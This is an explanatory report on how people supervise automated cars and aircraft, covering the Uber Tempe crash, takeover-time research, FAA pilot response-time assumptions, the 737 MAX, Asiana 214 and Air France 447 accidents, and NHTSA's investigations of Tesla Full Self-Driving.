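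A study by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, also supports the idea that experience matters. Owners who were used to their assistance systems were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off, while people who had borrowed an equipped car for a few weeks were *less* likely to be distracted with them on. The study compared each group's driving with and without assistance, so a general fondness for phones among owners doesn't explain the difference. However, drivers may switch the systems on mainly on easy roads, where they would be more distracted anyway.

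### The Tempe crash

Experience and training did not prevent the first death involving an automated test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a Level 4 system, which would drive by itself on mapped routes. Because the system was unfinished, the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had to supervise it constantly, much as a Level 2 driver does.

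Vasquez was a professional with far more preparation than private drivers get. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a training programme of at least three weeks, including closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had given her a performance award. Operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and phones were forbidden.

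Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Camera footage showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors detected Herzberg:

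| Time before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects her about 107 m ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
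| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as she takes over | Starts steering left |
| Impact | Speed 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 s afterwards |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could avoid the crash, not to make an impact less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began.

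The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The lower figure assumes that the operator first saw her as the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact and 74 metres away. It is slightly too low because it subtracts the full two seconds the car would have needed to stop. At the deceleration police measured, the car would have stopped in about 22 metres, so full braking could have begun as late as 2.6 seconds after the curve. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. In Tempe, Vasquez needed to respond instantly only because she had been looking down.

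About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond quickly when alerted, but as the crash approached, no alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible after 73 runs, but one crash can't prove it, and nobody compared her phone use with her behavior when driving manually. The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. In autumn 2017 the company cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators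 breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the standard braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's system on, put a second operator back in the car and added a new camera system. If the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the camera system immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor.

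The criminal case concerned only the supervisor, Vasquez. Prosecutors in another Arizona county reviewed Uber's role because of a potential conflict of interest in the county that includes Tempe. WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reported that in March 2019 they found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. They returned the case to the Phoenix area for prosecutors there to decide on other charges, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020.

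Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reports that her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB had reported that the personal phone was in the console. Vasquez herself had told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her eyes were off the road in every version, but if she was reading work messages, Uber would be partly responsible for the distraction. Her lawyer argued that with only one employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered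 that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

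## How long a person needs to notice a fault and respond

Even a supervisor who is watching closely needs time to notice a fault and correct it. Regulators and designers have to assume how long this takes, and some of the times they assume are much shorter than those researchers have measured.

### The assumed times

A test pilot who knows that a failure is coming could correct it almost at once. To make its tests of autopilot failures more realistic, the FAA therefore tells test pilots to wait. For an abrupt failure, or hardover, it normally allows at least one second for recognition, and a manufacturer that wants to assume less has to justify it. The pilot must recognise the failure from the aircraft's motion, the instruments or an alert, and movement of the control column alone doesn't count. A further delay before the pilot acts depends on the phase of flight:

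| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition | Total, with one second to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 2 s |
| Last moments before landing, below about 80 feet | None | 1 s |

The FAA assumes that pilots respond fastest to autopilot faults on approach, when the aircraft has the least height to spare. It reasons that pilots watch the aircraft more carefully on approach than in cruise, which is plausible. Tests that use these assumed delays help determine the minimum height for using the autopilot, so assuming a longer delay on approach would generally raise that height.

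UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. When a system approaches its limits, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a controlled stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. The system must therefore either anticipate its limits from far away or handle those seconds by itself.

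*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites two reviews of how long drivers need to take back control. One, which covered 17 studies, judged ten seconds adequate. The other judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

UN Regulation 171 does not specify a reaction time for Level 2 drivers, so they have no guaranteed time to respond. A Level 3 driver who is reading gets a warning and about ten seconds to respond, but a Level 2 driver may get only two seconds and no warning. These rules are consistent only if the Level 2 driver is actually watching.

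### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time, which they define as the time from a request to take over or a critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 averages for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

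The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody had a reason to hurry. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how quickly people choose to respond rather than how quickly they can. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

In experiments that directly compared drivers who were holding a device such as a phone with drivers who were not, holding one added 1.33 seconds to the response time. A takeover request shortened the response by 0.58 seconds compared with no request, and a few studies found that a sound or vibration shortened it by about 1.4 seconds compared with a visual request alone. People responded one second faster the second time they had to take over, but real drivers may not get that practice because their first emergency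 may be their only one.

The average response time for Level 2 was 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds for higher levels. This probably makes Level 2 drivers look faster than they are, because researchers had made them responsible for watching the road and they knew they were in an experiment. Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that times in real cars can differ substantially.

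An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with an invented standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If a system gave drivers exactly 2.7 seconds, about four in ten would not have enough time, and one in twenty would need five seconds or more.

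### A stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead

A Level 2 car is travelling at 120 km/h towards a stationary vehicle that its driver can recognise as a hazard only from 100 metres away, perhaps because it is dark. From that point, the car will reach the vehicle in three seconds. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 69 metres to stop, so the brakes must take effect within the first 31 metres, or 0.9 seconds. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, the driver has 0.6 seconds, less than any of the 520 averages, to notice the vehicle, understand that the car isn't going to stop, and press the pedal.

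| Driver's response time | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.6 s | Stops just in time |
| 1.0 s | Hits the vehicle at about 51 km/h |
| 2.14 s (average for Level 2) | Hits it at about 103 km/h |
| 2.72 s (average for all studies) | Hits it at 120 km/h, before the brakes take effect |

Steering around the vehicle takes less room. Moving two metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared takes one second, which leaves the driver two seconds to react. A quick driver could manage this if the next lane is free and the driver already knows it.

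Slowing down helps far more than reacting faster. At 90 km/h, a driver with the average Level 2 reaction time of 2.14 seconds can just stop within 100 metres. At 120 km/h, the same driver would need to recognise the hazard from about 150 metres away.

### After the first touch

Takeover time ends when the driver first touches the controls, but the danger usually continues after that. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined what happens next on real roads. They used recordings from 364 drivers who ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, either to drive the car or to record data while the manufacturer's own system drove. From 16,446 takeovers, they selected 6,206 in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another vehicle, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

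The study measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Drivers typically took 2.1 seconds to stop closing in or to restore the earlier margin, and about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

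Many of the responses in that 78.5% may have been gentle and safe, so the figure doesn't mean that most drivers responded badly. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, Wang and Zhou's equations imply that the time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes twice as hard as necessary to avoid a crash. For example, a driver closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead can avoid it by braking steadily at just over 1 metre per second squared, but the time to collision keeps falling at first unless the braking exceeds 2 metres per second squared.

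The 323 cases that reviewers classed as rapid closing are more worrying. In 40% of them, the time to collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. In about 30%, the video showed a vehicle ahead that the system's data recorded late, inconsistently or not at all. The recordings can't show which component was responsible, but the system cannot warn the driver about a vehicle it has not registered.

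Wang and Zhou could not measure response times in the usual sense, because many takeovers had no request from which to time the response. Their data also leave out drivers who should have taken over but didn't. But a design that allows time only for the driver's first touch of the controls leaves out the second or two when the driver is responding and the situation is still getting worse.

### Pilots who expect a failure and pilots who don't

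Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but in a 2013 simulator study they responded more slowly and made more mistakes when an emergency came as a surprise. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and his colleagues Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. All the pilots responded correctly when each event unfolded as it did in training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* summarises these results.

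Pilots in a simulator half expect something to go wrong, so they probably handle a real surprise during a routine flight less well. The result also casts some doubt on regular simulator checks, because a pilot who has rehearsed an engine failure many times may have learned to deal with that exercise rather than with engine failures in general.

Test pilots, on whose performance certification often depends, seem to react faster than airline pilots. In a small simulator study reported by Werfelman (2023), airline pilots took an average of about 43 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed readings, while test pilots took about 23. These times are not directly comparable with the FAA's four seconds for a hardover, because a pilot with conflicting airspeed readings has to work out which instrument to believe. But modern aircraft can fail in similarly confusing ways, as two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft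 did.

### The 737 MAX accidents

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS was separate from the autopilot and worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, but Boeing relied on them to correct MCAS errors much as they would correct autopilot errors.

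NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked. A sensor on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading was too high, which can mean the aircraft is close to a stall, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It needed a high reading from only one sensor. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

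Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counteract it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and immediately trim away any heavy forces on the column. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing assumed they would follow the memorised runaway-stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it. On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below catastrophic.

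Boeing had pilots test these assumptions in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser and not a faulty sensor, which would have triggered several alerts at the same time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an imminent stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. Extending the flaps stopped the activations for almost two minutes, until the crew retracted them. In the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation, but only partly towards the end, and the crash killed all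 189 people on board.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain switched off the stabiliser motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. So pilots could recover from the fault, but the two crews had the same alerts and reached different conclusions about what was wrong.

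Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim it back up about three seconds after MCAS stopped, or about 12 seconds after it had started. Boeing had assumed that pilots would begin this correction immediately. The captain was probably pulling on the column well before he began to trim, so the 12 seconds is his delay in trimming rather than his reaction time.

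MCAS activated again, and the captain countered it. The crew then discussed the stabiliser motor's switches and apparently turned the motor off, as the manual required. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the motor seems to have been on again. After two brief attempts to trim the nose up, MCAS activated once more and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had identified the right procedure, but by the time they carried it out, that step alone could not save the aircraft.

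### How a test procedure became a design assumption

After the second crash, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the aircraft. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces part of the problem to the FAA's test delays. The FAA had written those delays for test pilots, but manufacturers seemed to be using them as evidence that an ordinary pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

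For the 737 MAX, the calculation was simple. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

*0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees*

which a pilot should easily be able to overcome. At the same rate, the activations of nine and ten seconds on the accident flights would have moved it by about 2.4 to 2.7 degrees, more than twice as far. The calculation also covered a single activation, whereas MCAS kept starting again.

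A delay meant to stop test pilots from reacting unrealistically fast had come to be treated as the longest that an airline pilot was likely to take. The FAA's rules made this easy because manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was less than one second, so they could use one second without showing that it was long enough.

JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second delay goes back at least to 1968, when autopilots were less reliable and crews watched them constantly. Pilots in Casner's study took substantially longer than the FAA's figures to recognise and react to events, even events they expected. In several FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to respond to malfunctions.

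The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the outcome "catastrophic".

If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not recover, it might have had to rate the hazard catastrophic. A system that one faulty sensor could trigger would then have broken the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. JATR also found that Boeing had not assessed MCAS against the FAA's rule on human error in the cockpit. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, so safety now depends much less on how quickly pilots respond.

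A longer assumed delay would not have solved every problem. The Lion Air crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times over several minutes, so they had time to act but apparently never identified the cause. The NTSB therefore put more weight on the alerts. It recommended that manufacturers test pilots' responses with every alert that a failure would trigger, and that cockpits show more clearly which action comes first. JATR concentrated on the assumed response times, and wanted the FAA to base them on scientific studies that account for surprise and to make manufacturers justify the time they assume for each failure.

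### What Congress required

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119(c), which GAMA reproduces, gave the FAA 30 days to begin an expert review of the assumptions that it and manufacturers make about pilots. The review had to examine how long pilots need to respond to abnormal conditions, including failures that set off several conflicting warnings. It also had to compare the assumptions with research and operational data, and consider how much pilots' training and competence vary around the world.

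The section requires a review and, where appropriate, recommendations. It doesn't set a response time or require the FAA to adopt a new one. This is probably sensible, since no single response time would suit both a violent hardover and a slow drift, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the FAA has done what Congress wanted.

The clearest public sign of progress is that the FAA is examining individual projects more closely. Its *Certification Reform Efforts* states that the agency is expanding its evaluation of manufacturers' assumptions about human factors, including pilot response times. The agency has also set up a panel to advise on the certification of the Boeing 777X, as it did when it recertified the 737 MAX. But as of December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have replaced the one-second and three-second figures in its autopilot guidance or published studies that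 support them.

Valerie Gawron, a human-factors specialist at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, notes that the aviation industry has never had broad measurements of how pilots respond to problems on commercial flights, so cockpit design and training rely on estimates and rules of thumb. MITRE has demonstrated a way to take such measurements in flight, which could show how long ordinary crews take to respond when they aren't expecting a test.

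## When the supervisor does not know what the automation is doing

A supervisor who is alert and looking in the right place can still fail to step in because nothing shows that the automation needs help. In mode confusion, the automation is pursuing a different target from the one the supervisor has in mind. In masking, the automation compensates for a growing problem until it no longer can, and the supervisor then faces the whole problem at once. In undetected degradation, the automation gives no warning because it doesn't detect that it is operating outside its system boundaries.

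A better display can help with mode confusion, because the software has an accurate record of its own mode, but it can do much less about degradation that the software has not detected.

### A problem the autopilot hid

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when an engine on its right wing lost power. The aircraft slowed and tended to roll to the right. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left. It could not use the rudder, which a pilot would normally use to correct for a failed engine.

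The crew concentrated on the engine and the falling speed. The angle of the control wheel was a clue to the autopilot's correction, but the aircraft itself looked almost normal until the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. Without the correction, the aircraft rolled over and dived. It fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control, and two people were seriously injured. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and named reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

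Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in a car that steers to compensate for a crosswind or a slowly deflating tyre. A driver would probably feel the steady pull through the wheel, but not when driving hands-off.

### Asiana 214: the speed that nobody was holding

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain with only about 43 hours on the 777, and the pilot monitoring was an instructor. The radio signal that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, they ended up too high and tried to lose the excess height.

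At about 1,600 feet, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to a selected altitude. The crew had selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers by hand in flight level change mode switched the automatic thrust to HOLD, a mode that leaves them where the pilot put them.

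The pilot flying believed that the automatic thrust would still keep the aircraft at the selected 137 knots, as it would have in most situations. The 777 had a function that normally reactivated automatic thrust when the speed fell too low, but this function did not work in HOLD mode.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 90 s | Above target | Automatic thrust enters HOLD with the engines at idle |
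| About 35 s | 137 knots, the target | Aircraft passes 500 feet, descending too steeply |
| About 16 s | About 120 knots | Aircraft passes 200 feet; around this point the crew realise that they are low and slow |
| About 11 s | Still falling | Low-speed alert sounds |
| About 7 s | About 110 knots | Crew push the thrust levers forward |
| About 4 s | Near the minimum of 103 knots | Control column shakes to warn of a stall |

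The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries. The NTSB estimated that the crew could still have climbed away if they had acted 11 to 12 seconds before impact. The low-speed alert came at about that time, so the crew would have had to respond instantly.

Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. At that height the speed was exactly right, which may have reassured the crew, but it was falling quickly and the engines were at idle.

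The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. Contributing factors included fatigue, the instructor's weak supervision, and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained inadequately. Asiana put more of the blame on the automation's logic and the late alert, while Boeing maintained that the aircraft had worked as designed, and both were largely right. An FAA test pilot had objected to the same thrust logic during certification of the Boeing 787, several years before the crash.

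Both pilots' displays showed the word HOLD, as the rules on mode displays require, and also showed the falling speed. But none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change, and people who think a machine is holding the speed have less reason to check it.

### Air France 447: a sudden hand-back

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 measured its speed with three pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. While the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes and the speed readings became inconsistent. The final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), gives the sequence of events in Coordinated Universal Time.

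At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust soon followed. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up. About 11 seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds. The flight controls had also switched from their normal mode to a backup mode without the usual stall protection.

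The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed, though it would have kept flying safely if the nose and thrust had stayed roughly where they were. A stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust but mostly kept pulling back, although a stalled aircraft needs its nose lowered. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea shortly after 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

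The autopilot disconnected promptly when the airspeed readings disagreed, as Airbus had designed it to, so it did not hide a growing fault. But the messages on the cockpit screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of stall protection, and none plainly indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. The pilots had to work out the cause while flying by hand at high altitude, where the controls are sensitive. Neither co-pilot had trained for this failure at that altitude.

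Other cues were misleading. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and at times it commanded the pilots to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

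The BEA attributed the crash to the blocked probes and to the crew, who destabilised the flight path, did not connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure, and never identified the stall. Crews in similar incidents had kept control, so the crash was not inevitable when the autopilot disconnected. But the first error in the speed readings lasted at most about a minute, and by the time it ended the crew had stalled the aircraft. The BEA recommended training in manual flying at high altitude and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would have shown the stall directly.

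### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The main US investigation of undetected degradation in cars concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would decide whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*).

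FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software, called a degradation detection system, to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. The software may miss glare or fog, detect it too late, or give an alert too weak for the driver to notice.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

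A driver can usually see fog or low sun but can't tell how much they impair the car's cameras. A driver who squints and makes out the brake lights ahead may reasonably assume that the car has detected them too, especially if it has driven through glare many times before.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" only three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the degradation that glare causes. That would be an improvement if it works, but glare is only one of the conditions under investigation.

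Most of Tesla's defence is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. A car's owner needs to know how late the car warns its driver, even though companies have legitimate trade secrets.

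The alleged defect is that drivers did not get a usable warning, and a few well-documented crashes can establish that without comparing crash rates. Nine crashes among millions of cars can't show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver. The real number of crashes is probably higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA was examining six more incidents.

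### A quieter alert

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla why it made these changes and what it knew about their effect on drivers' ability to respond. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real cases.

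False alarms are a serious problem for any detector of rare conditions. In an invented example, the cameras are badly impaired in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others produces 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten is correct. If engineers make it less sensitive, so that it catches 70% and gives false alarms in 0.1% of the other minutes, about four alerts in ten are correct. Drivers will take those alerts more seriously, but the detector now misses 30 dangerous minutes instead of five. Tesla may have had a better reason for softening the alert, but in aviation, losing the autopilot triggers a red warning with sound.

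NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or even that it was their job to step in. The letter therefore asks Tesla to justify 15 public statements. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over when visibility drops.

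Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash and the full list of driver alerts. The extension also covers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion or asked for a recall in this case.

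### Red lights and oncoming lanes

In other incidents the cameras had a clear view, but the car did something its driver did not expect. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an inquiry on 7 October 2025 into about 2.9 million Teslas. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports describe cars running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic.

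In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Some owners complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and in some of the lane changes into oncoming traffic, the driver seems to have had "little notice" or chance to intervene.

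A driver whose car has stopped correctly at a red light has good reason to relax. If the car then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared while the light is still red, a driver who responds in 2.14 seconds, the Level 2 average, stops about 7.4 metres past the line. This assumes hard braking and another 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage. If the first lane of crossing traffic begins 5 metres past the line, the front of the car will be in it. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds stops after about 4 metres, short of that lane. However, a driver might well need the extra 0.6 seconds to check that the light is still red.

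Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2, and NHTSA accepts that the driver remains responsible. However, NHTSA is examining whether some unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision".

No reliable figures for the warning time are public yet. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for the time between the first alert and each violation, and for an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, some of which may describe the same incident. Complaints are weak evidence about timing, because a driver who was looking elsewhere will also feel that there was no warning. Vehicle logs and video should settle many of these cases.

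NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline for the last of the crash-by-crash answers from 19 January 2026 to 17 April. The inquiry still appears to be at the preliminary stage, with no published finding.

### What tests of the remedies have found

*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reports an eye-tracking study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight of about an hour. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic readings much more than the mode display. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself, and sometimes saw the new mode without understanding what it meant for the aircraft. The Asiana crew's failure to notice HOLD was therefore not unusual.

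Displays can work better if they describe the aircraft's behaviour instead of the control mode. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, a NASA report by Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), airline pilots handled automated climbs and descents better after training in the system's logic, and better still when they also had such a display. The researchers did not test the display without the training, so it may help untrained people less.

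Drivers have trouble with mode displays too. In 2019, IIHS researchers showed 80 people videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes with Level 2 assistance. Without a short introduction to the dashboard symbols, most struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. The introduction helped, but many who received it still could not explain why the system had stopped assisting.

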